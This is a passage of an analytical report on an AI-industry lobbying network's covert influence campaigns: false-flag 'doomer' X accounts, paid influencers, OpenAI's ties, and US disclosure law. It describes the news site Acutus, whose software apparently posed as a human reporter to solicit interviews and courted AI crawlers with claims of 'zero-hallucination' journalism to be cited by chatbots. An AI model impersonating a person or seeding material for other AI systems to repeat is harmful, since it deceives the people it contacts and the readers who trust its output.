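But that reading is strained. A vendor sells something to a customer, and an organisation doesn't ordinarily explain the artistic purpose of accounts that a supplier ran for its own purposes. If Build American AI had not been the customer, it had good reason to say so when a journalist accused it of funding a fake extremist. The natural conclusion is that the group was paying the firm that ran the accounts, and probably paying for the accounts themselves. The October report was therefore out of date if it meant that nobody had confirmed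 a link to the network, but correct if it meant only that nobody has published an invoice, an amount or an explicit acknowledgement of payment.

The money is harder to trace further back. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* cites federal election data showing that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, a period that includes the first months of the two accounts' AI posting. By the beginning of March 2026, Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, not counting salaries. It must therefore have had more money, either from later transfers by the super PAC or from donors it doesn't have to name.

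Leading the Future helped to fund the organisation that appears to have hired the vendor, but its money can't be traced to a particular post once it is pooled with other donors' money. If the super PAC and an undisclosed donor each gave half of the organisation's budget, it would be meaningless to ask which of them paid for the rifle post.

Tax records are unlikely to provide the missing information. A nonprofit's annual return lists only its five highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000 in the year, and two meme accounts could cost far less than that.

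It is even less clear who gave the instructions. The posts about Altman give reason to doubt that anyone senior read each one in advance. Greg Brockman, one of the super PAC's main donors, is president of the company that Altman runs, and it would be strange for an operation with such a donor to approve posts likening Altman to a murderous caterpillar. A loosely supervised vendor, told in general terms to make doomers look crazy, would explain the posts better. The client would still be responsible for much of what followed, because threatening language is one of the first things anyone would write for that character.

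### Parody or false flag

Parody imitates its target and exaggerates. Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator on American television for nine years, and nobody accused him of running a false-flag operation, because viewers could tell he was joking: he was a known comedian on a comedy channel. The same monologue from an unknown man on an ordinary news channel would not have been parody, because viewers could have taken it as sincere.

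Some of Jonathan Doomer's material reads as comedy. The surname is a joke, the dryer lint is absurd, and someone who wanted to frame AI critics as terrorists could have written something more believable. On this view, the account was clumsy satire, and its critics are pretending not to see the humour.

People on X seldom see an account as a whole. They see one reply, with a name and a small picture, in someone else's conversation. A picture of a rifle under a warning about AI contains no exaggeration that would mark it as a joke, since actual extremists post such pictures. The surname "Doomer" is only a weak sign of a joke, because real activists often adopt their opponents' insults. The invented story about quitting a job made the character more believable, which suits deception better than comedy. X requires parody accounts to identify themselves, but someone looking at a screenshot of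 a reply would not see a label in the profile.

Parody is also an odd description of "Doomers are dumb", which imitated nobody. It mocked AI critics from the industry's side, under a name that made its opinion clear. But readers didn't know that a lobbying group's vendor was behind the posts, and the fact that they were jokes doesn't make up for that. If the page had carried Build American AI's name, its memes would have been just as tasteless, but people could have held the group responsible for them at the time. It is hard to believe that a group whose director was writing earnest articles about civil debate would have put its name on a meme about people with Down syndrome.

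The false-flag charge applies only to Jonathan Doomer, and the admission makes it much stronger than it could have been on 3 June. It is now clear that a vendor to the opposing side wrote the posts, so a sceptic can no longer say that the account might belong to a sincere and unpleasant doomer. By calling the posts parody, Build American AI also conceded that they were meant to make AI critics look ridiculous. Whether the operator wanted to fool readers is still disputed. The cover story and the months of staged argument suggest so, but the sillier posts suggest that he or she didn't mind much if some readers saw through it. This mixture lets the operator leave readers to take the threats seriously and point to the jokes if anyone complains. "False flag" seems a fair name for this, even if the operator thought of it as comedy.

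The Tech Oversight Project went further and accused Leading the Future of funding "false-flag calls for violence". The posts that Lorenz and Johnston describe don't quite support that. The rifle image is menacing, and the lint campaign is at least a boast about sabotage, but neither calls for attacking a person. A complaint about double standards is more defensible. People around the super PAC were telling the public that heated language about AI leads to violence, while a contractor for its sister group was making up some of that language and attributing it to the other side. The account was reckless if they believed their own warnings, and if they didn't, they were using an attack on a man's home to score a point.

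### The accounts since June

It is unclear whether either account is still posting. Build American AI doesn't appear to have said that it closed them or dismissed the vendor, and X hasn't announced a suspension.

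## The AI-written news site and the paid influencers

In the spring of 2026, between the exposures of Doomer Daylight and the June pair, journalists uncovered two larger campaigns. Johnston reported on 24 April that a news site called The Wire by Acutus seemed to have no human reporters. About a week later, Lorenz wrote in WIRED that Build American AI was paying social media personalities to praise American AI and warn about China. Neither campaign relied on an anonymous X account, but both raise the same questions about who did the work, who paid for it and who knew about it.

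### An interview request from "Michael Chen"

In mid-April, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy advocacy group Encode, got an email from a reporter named Michael Chen asking for comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already included the story's full headline, described the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written Q&A. Calvin sent a screenshot to Johnston, who couldn't find any Michael Chen connected with the publication.

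Acutus had started on 29 December 2025 and had since published 94 full-length articles, or about four every five days. It named no reporters, editors or owner. Pangram, an AI-text detector that should be more reliable on articles than on tweets, flagged 69 percent of the articles as fully AI-generated and 28 percent as partly so. It attributed the remaining three articles to humans.

Johnston had better evidence than the detector's result. The developers of Acutus had left the staff's private editing screens in the program that visitors' browsers download to display the site, so anyone could read the screens' labels. One form had a box for background information that the AI would use "when generating questions and writing the story". A large button was labeled "Generate Story Draft", and another let the user try again.

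The site also exposed records of how the software had been used, which the labels alone could not show. The web address that supplied articles to the homepage also returned each article's internal history. After drafting a story, the software reviewed it for problems, including in style, sourcing and the accuracy of quotations. It then proposed corrections, which somebody, presumably a person, accepted or rejected. Some records preserved the original wording in a field called "aiOriginalText", which suggests that AI wrote the original draft.

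In the median article, 44 seconds passed between the first flagged problem being settled and the last, and publication followed 10 seconds later. These figures don't include any time an editor may have spent reading the draft before settling the first problem. But somebody at Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles while the software's overall verdict was still "needs_revision", which a careful editor probably wouldn't have done.

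The code also referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", so Johnston concluded that Chen was software. A person could have sent the email under a false name, with a chatbot's help, but the code makes Johnston's explanation more likely. At least one expert, the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, had answered such a request. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists.

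People were still involved. Several articles quoted unnamed Republican operatives, some supposedly close to the Senate leadership, and Johnston suspects that someone typed these quotes into the system. If so, that person either had political contacts or made them up.

### From the site to the super PAC

Johnston traced Acutus to Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs, then to Targeted Victory, a Novus client, and finally to Leading the Future. Each organisation is connected to the next, but it is hard to show that those connections had anything to do with Acutus.

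The link to Hynes is the best supported. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Hynes had written or retweeted two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes, speaking for Novus, praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy, which suited a home builders' association on the Novus client list. In January, the site published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who negotiate drug prices for insurers, 10 days before President Trump signed a law to rein them in. The log for that article listed statements from PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, which was also a Novus client, but the published text quoted nobody from the group.

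The log entry is weaker evidence than it looks, because PhRMA publishes many statements that software could have collected automatically. Still, Novus, a New Hampshire firm, was probably involved with the site. Its president promoted the site, which had almost no readers, and appeared in it as an expert, and the site's articles benefited the firm's clients. Novus may have owned the site or only placed articles there.

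The evidence for the rest of the chain is much weaker. Targeted Victory was the third name on the client list on Novus's website, which suggests that it had hired Novus for something, but a list of names doesn't show what the work was or when it took place. The work could have been for a Senate race in New England, for example. Targeted Victory also has other clients, so even if it ordered articles about AI, it wasn't necessarily doing so for the super PAC.

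Johnston filled this gap by comparing talking points. Roughly 14 of the articles, about 15 percent, dealt with AI, and he thought they matched Leading the Future's arguments. But Hynes regularly retweeted messages in line with the super PAC's, including some from Nathan Leamer, so the overlap is no better evidence of payment than it was for Doomer Daylight. Applying the same method to the drug articles could connect Acutus to PhRMA in fewer steps and with better evidence.

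The site also served other interests. Johnston judged that more than a third of its articles read like paid advocacy for causes that included cryptocurrency, cinema owners and several Republican Senate campaigns. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) made the stronger claim that almost all of the articles supported issues and companies that Novus represents.

Johnston also made two different claims about the network's role. He wrote in his headline that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, and in the body that OpenAI itself seemed to be funding it through super PACs and PR firms. Elsewhere he wrote only that the super PAC "may be using" it. The super PAC later gave some support to the claim about use but none to the claim about funding.

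### What Leading the Future conceded

In its reply on X, which Obsolete quotes, Leading the Future blamed a third-party vendor acting without its knowledge and said it did not use the platform itself. It wrote that the vendor's "engagement with us has been terminated".

The super PAC thereby conceded that a vendor working for it had apparently used Acutus, but not that the super PAC had paid for the site, asked for any article or known that the vendor was using software to pose as reporters. It did not name the vendor or identify the articles. The connection between the articles and the vendor's work for the super PAC is an inference, though a reasonable one, since a client has less reason to dismiss a vendor over work done for someone else.

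The reply also didn't confirm the role of Targeted Victory, which was Johnston's only link between Novus and the super PAC. The words "engagement with us" suggest that the vendor dealt directly with Leading the Future. The vendor is unlikely to have been Targeted Victory, because the super PAC would then have dismissed a firm that one of its two leaders co-founded. It may have been Novus, working under a contract that Johnston hadn't found, or a company he never mentioned. Johnston could therefore be right that the site and the super PAC were connected but wrong about how.

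Later accounts lost these distinctions. On 4 May 2026, The Tech Oversight Project wrote in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* that the Midas Project had exposed Leading the Future as being "behind" the site. Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor. But Johnston's article mentioned that nonprofit only for its list of "grassroots" supporters, and the super PAC, not Build American AI, acknowledged a vendor.

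### Whether anybody read it

A reader commenting under Johnston's article praised his work but thought he was making too much of the site. Acutus looked to the reader like the project of someone unprincipled who knew little about journalism. The reader called it "annoying and deceptive" but "largely inconsequential", and thought its main victims were the people it interviewed, who could have protected themselves by looking for a list of staff.

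The objection is strong. Four posts on X in four months amount to almost no audience, and Johnston found almost nothing about the site on Google, so if the super PAC paid for any of this, it got very little for its money.

Other sites of this kind have used paid advertising to reach readers. The Los Angeles Times' *Mystery Ohio news site boosting Ramaswamy’s Amy Acton ad tied to California* (2026) reports that in 2024 a researcher identified seven supposed news outlets linked to the Lincoln Media Foundation, a conservative Californian nonprofit. The foundation's media group had spent a little over $63,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads, which appeared on screens up to 18 million times, at a cost of at least $3.50 per thousand appearances. The foundation has no known connection to Leading the Future, but its example shows that an owner can make an obscure site visible quickly and cheaply. There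 is no sign that anybody advertised Acutus.

The operators may have been aiming the site at chatbots. Johnston found that it gave specific AI companies' crawlers permission to read it and included files meant to help chatbots use its contents. One of these files described the articles as independent journalism with a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". A chatbot that searches the web might then cite Acutus to somebody who had never heard of it, though nobody appears to have shown that this happened. Counting links on X wouldn't reveal such citations.

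Acutus wrote a critical article about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, over remarks he had made on his podcast about people burning down data centres. The article listed the clients of Sherman's unrelated video production business and reported that Acutus had contacted each of them to ask whether they meant to keep working with him. Those inquiries could lose him clients even if nobody read the article. Sherman's remarks were a legitimate subject for a news story, but an anonymous outlet with an undisclosed interest was putting pressure on his income.

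In August, Plagiarism Today found that Acutus was still online but had not published an article since the story broke. The site probably stopped because it was of little use to anyone once people knew what it was. If Leading the Future's vendor was only one customer among many, losing it wouldn't by itself have been a reason to stop covering drug prices and Senate races.

### Paying people with real followers

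Lorenz learned of the influencer campaign from an invitation to join it. SM4, an influencer marketing agency, was offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI. Several other creators told Lorenz they had received similar offers. An SM4 staffer said the client wanted the videos to mention China and "why beating China is so important".

The client had supplied sample wording, which The Tech Oversight Project quotes from the WIRED article. The creator was to say that she had "just learned" how hard China was trying to beat the United States in AI, and that if China succeeded, it might get her and her children's personal data and take American jobs. She was to end by declaring that she was on "Team USA". A creator who read this aloud would be presenting an advertiser's message as something she had learned herself.

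In an earlier, gentler phase of the campaign, in the first days of April, lifestyle influencers posted about American innovation, jobs and the everyday uses of AI. They included Uche Madson, who had 412,000 followers on Instagram, and Melissa Strahle, who had 1.4 million. The influencers labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser. By the time The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, checked Strahle's post for *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, its summary of the WIRED story, someone had edited the text to add that she was proud to work with Build American AI.

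A briefing document for influencers said the group wanted to move beyond "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators to left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and male lifestyle influencers. Their followers might have discounted the message if they had known it came from a group run by a former Targeted Victory executive and funded by a super PAC. Omitting the name therefore helped the advertiser, whether or not anyone planned it.

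Lorenz's evidence leaves little room for dispute about who was paying, and it is much stronger than anything Johnston had on Acutus. Lorenz had the offer itself, the client's instructions and a member of the agency's staff, while Johnston started with a finished product and worked back towards a possible client.

Lorenz also reported that the agency claimed to answer to Josh Vlasto. If that is true, one of the super PAC's two leaders was supervising a campaign that officially belonged to its nonprofit sister group. It would also partly show who gave the instructions, which is unknown in nearly every other case. But the claim comes from the agency, and agencies have a reason to name their most important contact when recruiting. Emails between SM4 and Vlasto would show whether it is true.

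Nobody seems to have measured whether the campaign's videos changed any minds, and follower counts give only a rough upper limit on how many of a creator's regular audience might have seen a post. The price was modest for such a well-funded group. A hundred TikTok videos at $5,000 each would cost $500,000, about a tenth of what Build American AI later spent on television in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas.

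### Later influencers, and some bots

In November, Philip Dowdell wrote in Model Republic about a group of mostly right-wing influencers who he believes worked through a different company, Urban Legend. The company apparently pays by results rather than a flat fee. A creator posts a shortened link that redirects almost instantly through a tracking address to the promoted article. The tracking address contains a code for the creator and the campaign, so the company can count clicks or sign-ups and pay accordingly. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

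Only one disclosed ad mentioned Build American AI, which is not enough evidence to attribute all of these to it. Urban Legend has many clients, and one of the most common themes was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke". A network whose donors include OpenAI's president seems unlikely to pay for that message. The disclosed post does suggest that Build American AI was buying influence on the right as well as the left.

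Obsolete also mentions, in one sentence with little detail, that Johnston documented pornographic bot accounts named Melanie boosting posts affiliated with groups that Leading the Future backs. Somebody may have bought the engagement. But spam accounts also repost all kinds of political material to look like real users, and anyone can buy fake engagement for somebody else's posts, even to embarrass the person who posted. It would help to know whether the same bots also boosted similar posts by unrelated people.

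### "A vendor did it"

Leading the Future blamed a vendor for Acutus in April, and Build American AI attributed the two doomer accounts to a vendor in June. Both explanations are believable because political groups hire outside firms for almost everything. But they leave out the most important facts: what each group asked for and what it saw before the public did.

Documents from the influencer campaign show how Build American AI handled one vendor. The group specified the audience and even supplied sentences for the creators to speak, which makes it harder to assume that its contractors generally did as they liked. But a campaign that recruits dozens of strangers needs written instructions, while a client could order a pair of meme accounts in a single phone call and never look at them again. Doomer Daylight has no known vendor and no acknowledged client.

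The influencers were the least deceptive of these campaigns. Strahle and Madson appeared under their own names and told viewers that they were advertising, but did not name the sponsor. Acutus hid its owner and its customers, and apparently let experts believe that they were writing to a person. "Jonathan Doomer" went further by attributing statements to the sponsor's opponents that they had not made. But the influencers probably reached far more people than the news site did. A mild deception shown to a million followers may well matter more than a gross one that hardly anybody sees, although that depends on how many viewers would have cared who was paying.

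The network's concessions also varied. It claimed ignorance about Acutus, but not in its quoted reply about the doomer accounts. With the influencers, the most visible concession was that the sponsor's name was later added to Strahle's post. Each concession came only when a journalist had published or was about to publish.

Later events make the April explanation look worse. Forty days passed between Johnston's article on Acutus and the exposure of the doomer accounts. If Leading the Future was as surprised by its vendor as it said, an obvious next step was to ask every other contractor, including those of the nonprofit it funded, whether they were running anything similar. Perhaps nobody asked, the vendor behind the accounts kept quiet, or somebody asked, got an honest answer and didn't object.

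## How far the network can be tied to OpenAI

Johnston's October video attributes these campaigns to "OpenAI's political machine". The phrase fits if OpenAI paid for or directed the network, but only loosely if OpenAI's executives gave their own money or helped set it up. There is good evidence that the executives did both. OpenAI denies paying for or directing any part of the network, and the main evidence against that denial is a few text messages from Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI.

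### Company money

OpenAI's fullest denial is *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a statement dated 1 June. OpenAI wrote that it had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It promised to be transparent if that changed.

On a strict reading, those words don't cover Build American AI, which is a nonprofit, but other denials do. In May, an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had given neither Leading the Future nor Build American AI "funding or any other support". Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesman, later told Transformer that none of the affiliated groups, including the nonprofits, had ever received money from OpenAI.

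Outsiders can check only some of the network's possible ties to OpenAI. The company isn't among the five main donors to Leading the Future, but any payment it made to Build American AI might never become public.

Leamer, who ought to know his own group's funders, contradicted the denials. On 3 May he texted Transformer that he had four separate funders for "this project" and that "OpenAI is just one of them".

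Leamer may have meant Greg Brockman. People in politics often refer to a donor by the name of the donor's company, and Leamer was writing informally, by text. The number four fits if the Brockmans count as one donor and Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm count as three, though it would be odd to count two men and the firm they founded separately. Leamer could also have been counting companies whose executives had given money, which according to the Tech Oversight Project include Palantir.

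Loose wording seems a likelier explanation for Leamer's message than a secret payment. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), so it would take a large risk by lying about a payment that people in two organisations would know about. Still, Leamer doesn't appear to have publicly retracted or explained the message.

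WIRED reported that OpenAI had repeatedly tried to clarify that it does not "directly" fund any super PACs. Obsolete hints that this wording leaves room for indirect funding. But "directly" appears in a reporter's paraphrase of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, so the company may not have chosen the word. Nobody has identified an intermediary that passed on OpenAI's money.

Johnston went further than Leamer. A subheading in his April article on Acutus placed Targeted Victory at the centre of "OpenAI's $125 million political operation". That description counts Andreessen Horowitz's money as OpenAI's.

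### The Brockmans' $25 million

Nobody disputes that Greg and Anna Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million, but there is disagreement about whose purposes the money served. OpenAI says the couple acted "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company".

In a February 2026 interview with WIRED, Brockman tied his political giving to OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures", according to Attack of the Fanboy's account of the interview, *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He also praised the few politicians who support AI even though it isn't popular. Obsolete cites his appeal to the mission as a reason people in Washington connect the donation with OpenAI. The appeal could as easily be read as separating the donation from the company, since Brockman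 was saying that the cause mattered more than any employer.

Before 2025, Brockman's largest political donation had been $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. In September 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, in addition to what they gave Leading the Future. He started giving more than 4,000 times as much just as governments were deciding how to regulate his industry, so he probably had that industry in mind. OpenAI's competitors stood to benefit as well as OpenAI.

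Brockman's position makes it hard for outsiders to separate him from the company. In July 2026 he took over the ChatGPT business, and CNBC described him as OpenAI's "new second-in-command", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He also signed Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf, which commits it to working with independent auditors. He therefore speaks for OpenAI on the same policy questions he has spent his own money on.

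Theodore Schleifer, a New York Times reporter quoted by Obsolete, argues that this ambiguity is the purpose of giving in a personal capacity, because it lets a company disown an executive's donation when it is embarrassing and take credit for it when convenient.

Schleifer is right that calling the donation personal reveals little, because OpenAI would do that whether or not it was part of a company plan. But that doesn't establish that there was a plan, and OpenAI isn't known to have ever publicly claimed the donation as its own. It may not need to claim the donation for Congress to treat the super PAC's positions as OpenAI's. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because the company's top executives fund it.

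If Kasten is right, OpenAI gets some of a large donor's influence without asking for it. It also gets the blame, and its staff have to explain that the company's views differ. Shantanu Jain, a researcher at OpenAI, was pleased that colleagues could now show the June statement to congressional staff, which suggests the confusion had been a nuisance.

### Lehane and the founding of the super PAC

The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman, Lehane and Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, took part in the early conversations that led to the super PAC. WIRED later wrote that Lehane "helped set up" the group. According to Transformer, he was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its two partisan committees and Build American AI.

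An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged to Transformer that the founders consulted Lehane when they were setting up the super PAC, but said he has no current involvement. How much he did remains in dispute. The Tech Oversight Project calls the super PAC his "brainchild", which leaves out McCune. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Josh Vlasto as one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but that is weak evidence because press offices often ignore part of a question.

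Lehane and Vlasto's history makes the belief more plausible. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Acutus had approached for an interview, says that Lehane effectively created Fairshake, the crypto network for which Vlasto was the main spokesman. Lehane also sits on the board of Coinbase, a crypto exchange. Calvin is not neutral, but it would be unsurprising if Lehane had recommended someone he had worked with.

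Lehane's advice is difficult to square with OpenAI's claim that it gave these groups no "other support", because an experienced strategist's help is valuable to a new super PAC. The June statement does not mention Lehane. OpenAI could reply that he gave the advice as a private citizen, since the company lets employees advise political organisations in their personal capacities. That would be harder to accept for him than for an engineer who volunteers on a campaign, because political strategy is his job.

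Lehane told WIRED he was "not involved" in the group's daily work or decisions and had given it no feedback since its launch. He also said he had advised Brockman about political spending only "in a very general way". In another interview, he said OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote on X that the super PAC would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could still end it in that form. He invited corrections, and Obsolete notes that nobody offered any. The reports about the early conversations give some support to his claim about the founding. His claim that Lehane could end the super PAC looks doubtful, because it kept operating after Brockman decided to stop giving. Reuters found it trying to influence at least 48 congressional races in October.

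### Whether OpenAI has a say

Transformer also asked Leamer how he, Lehane and Leading the Future's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Vlasto, divided the work. He replied that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. In its June statement, OpenAI denied that it directs the super PAC or has "visibility into their operations". Hunt says that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions.

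Leamer and Hunt could both be right, since donors can offer opinions and leave the decisions to others. Most people who give a political group $25 million expect access to someone there. OpenAI's claim to have no visibility is harder to reconcile with Leamer's message. If Brockman was one of the funders Leamer meant, he knew something about the group's plans and still knew it while working at OpenAI. But Leamer said the funders talked to Moffatt and Vlasto, so he may have been describing conversations he didn't attend.

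Brockman's own remarks are ambiguous. The Wall Street Journal reported that he said in May he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions, which suggests he wasn't making them. In June he wrote to OpenAI staff that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it", according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. If "the ship" was Leading the Future, he believed he might be able to change its course, but he may only have meant the trouble it was causing inside OpenAI.

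He did have some leverage, because a group waiting for a large donation has a reason to please the donor. In February the super PAC told The New York Times that the couple's second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but it never came.

Around May and June, the network's positions moved closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it dropped that support and endorsed a much stricter bill, SB 315. Build American AI soon endorsed SB 315 too. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, a New York law that OpenAI had suggested as a model for federal rules. Meanwhile, the American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both measures.

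The network moved towards OpenAI's position and away from the apparent preferences of its largest donor, as one would expect if Brockman or Lehane had influence. But Moffatt and Vlasto could also have decided to soften their message without hearing from anyone at OpenAI. The public was turning against the industry, and the Illinois bill had already passed when Build American AI endorsed it, so the group gave up nothing by doing so.

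### Objections from employees

Some of the strongest pressure on Brockman came from OpenAI employees. They had taken their concerns to Lehane's global affairs team, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed him to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, one of them told Transformer. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the company's statement to staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

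About ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on the company's Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become such a distraction. He said he and his wife had no plans to give more. The message became public when The New York Times obtained it and reported it on 30 September (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future. That is less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans gave, so it mattered more as a protest than as a contribution. The Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. His message supports this, but he had already let the first quarter pass without paying, before the May meeting, so he may also have had doubts of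 his own.

The dispute makes it harder to see the donation as purely private, because Brockman discussed it with employees on a company channel and was worried about its effect on the company. It also makes it harder to see OpenAI as a single actor with a single plan. Obsolete reconciles these two points by suggesting that executives keep the dirty work at a distance because their own researchers, who are hard to replace, would object to it. That is possible, but the facts are equally consistent with Brockman making a large donation and badly misjudging how his colleagues would react.

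### Different policies and larger donors

Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that the super PAC and OpenAI's global affairs team have "entirely opposite views on certain issues". By September this was true at least of their stated positions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. OpenAI was also backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI labs.

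Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". One of the candidates it backed, Andy Barr of Kentucky, wanted a federal law to stop states from regulating AI. The network had run a $10 million campaign for such a law in 2025.

The case of Alex Bores is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI controlled Leading the Future. The super PAC spent millions of dollars against Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a law OpenAI was suggesting as a national model. Either OpenAI didn't control the super PAC or its praise for the law wasn't sincere.

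Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they can see where public opinion is. OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield gives that criticism some basis. The company may instead have changed its mind after its president had already paid for a campaign based on its old views.

OpenAI and the super PAC still want much the same thing on data centres. Leading the Future campaigns against candidates who favour a moratorium on building them. Yildirim, citing Axios, notes that OpenAI backs the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centres and to prevent future moratoriums. But OpenAI and the super PAC could share this interest without either directing the other, and most large AI companies need data centres.

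Andreessen Horowitz, the larger donor, is at least as plausible a source of influence. The firm has long argued against state AI laws, warning of a "patchwork", and the super PAC used the same word.

### OpenAI and the anonymous accounts

No public evidence shows that OpenAI knew who was behind Doomer Daylight, "Doomers are dumb" or "Jonathan Doomer", or that it paid for or ordered the accounts. Build American AI's admission connects the two June accounts to a vendor and to the nonprofit, but not to the donors or their companies.

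OpenAI told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. For the Brockmans, that can be true only of direct donations, because they helped fund the super PAC that funds the nonprofit. Philip Dowdell's description of Build American AI as "connected to" Brockman, in a November article in Model Republic, is fair in this limited sense, but there is no sign that Brockman chose how the nonprofit spent its money.

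The Tech Oversight Project claims that Kwon amplified the accounts' content, which is the most direct contact alleged between an OpenAI executive and the accounts. As with Vlasto, sharing a post wouldn't show that he knew who wrote it. Following an account would show even less, because people follow accounts they dislike or have forgotten about. Evidence that he posted one of the images before the account did, or discussed the accounts privately with Vlasto, would be stronger.

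Kwon's part in the June statement is, if anything, a reason to think he didn't know where the posts came from. In it, OpenAI told advocacy groups not to use "tactics like astroturfing", and Kwon presented it to staff two days before Lorenz and Johnston exposed the pair. Someone who knew would have had good reason to avoid any part in the statement, though people don't always take that kind of care.

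By then OpenAI's leaders must have known about the network's reputation, because journalists had already written about Acutus and the paid influencers. Obsolete asks whether Lehane or Brockman ever told Leading the Future to stop, and OpenAI didn't respond to its questions. About a week after Build American AI admitted that a vendor ran the two accounts, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more. The public parts of his message don't mention the accounts, so they don't show that the two events are connected.

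## What US law and X's rules require of anonymous political posts

For months, a vendor for Build American AI ran two X accounts without telling readers whom it worked for. Federal law probably allowed this, because US disclosure rules mostly cover election spending and paid advertising, not free posts about policy disputes.

### A free post from a paid vendor

In a hypothetical case, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the same type as Build American AI, pays a marketing firm $3,000 a month. The firm opens an X account under an invented name and posts a meme ridiculing people who fear AI. X charges nothing for the account or the post, and the meme mentions no candidate.

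The meme doesn't have to name its sponsor. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, requires a disclaimer naming the sponsor only on certain "public communications". According to *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, these include any made by a political committee, such as a super PAC, and any that urge the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate or ask for contributions. The meme fits none of these descriptions, and it isn't a public communication anyway. Under the eCFR's *Public communication*, internet material counts only if somebody pays to place or promote it on another person's website, app or advertising platform.

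The nonprofit paid a fee to the marketing firm, but the FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024), which explains the current wording, states that the money has to go to the platform. If a committee pays an individual to create a post for that individual's own followers, the post falls outside the definition.

The FEC's reasoning fits this example less well than its wording does. The FEC exempted paid individuals because they speak to followers who have sought them out. An invented persona has no views of its own to seek out, and "Jonathan Doomer" posted in other people's conversations, where readers hadn't chosen to follow him. A future Commission could treat influencers and sockpuppets differently, but it would have to write a new rule.

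The FEC's *Internet communications and activity* (2006) describes an older exemption that lets people campaign online without reporting anything, as long as nobody pays them. The marketing firm can't use that exemption, but it doesn't need to, because mocking a school of opinion doesn't count as spending on an election.

The firm has no report to file either. Vendors don't register with the FEC, and the federal lobbying law covers contacts with lawmakers, officials and their staff, not attempts to change public opinion. Some states, including New York, require reports on campaigns that urge the public to press lawmakers about a bill, but a post that only jokes about doomers doesn't urge anyone to do that.

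The nonprofit's annual tax return wouldn't show the arrangement, because it doesn't have to list a contractor paid only $36,000 a year. The public version also omits donors' names, which 501(c)(4)s haven't had to give even to the IRS since 2020. The same rules apply to Public First Action, the nonprofit that leads the rival network, and Koltai notes that it doesn't have to disclose its donors or payments.

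A super PAC that funds the nonprofit has to report that payment. Its filings must give the name and address of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. The filings would not show the nonprofit's own payment to the firm that made the meme.

### Promotion, elections and influencers

If the nonprofit pays X to show the meme to more people, the meme becomes a public communication. The FEC extended its definition of that term to promoted posts in 2024 because an advertiser could otherwise have posted something for free, paid to spread it and argued that it needed no disclaimer. The nonprofit's meme still wouldn't need a disclaimer, because the nonprofit isn't a political committee and the meme doesn't ask for votes. If Leading the Future paid for the promotion, the meme would need one whatever its subject.

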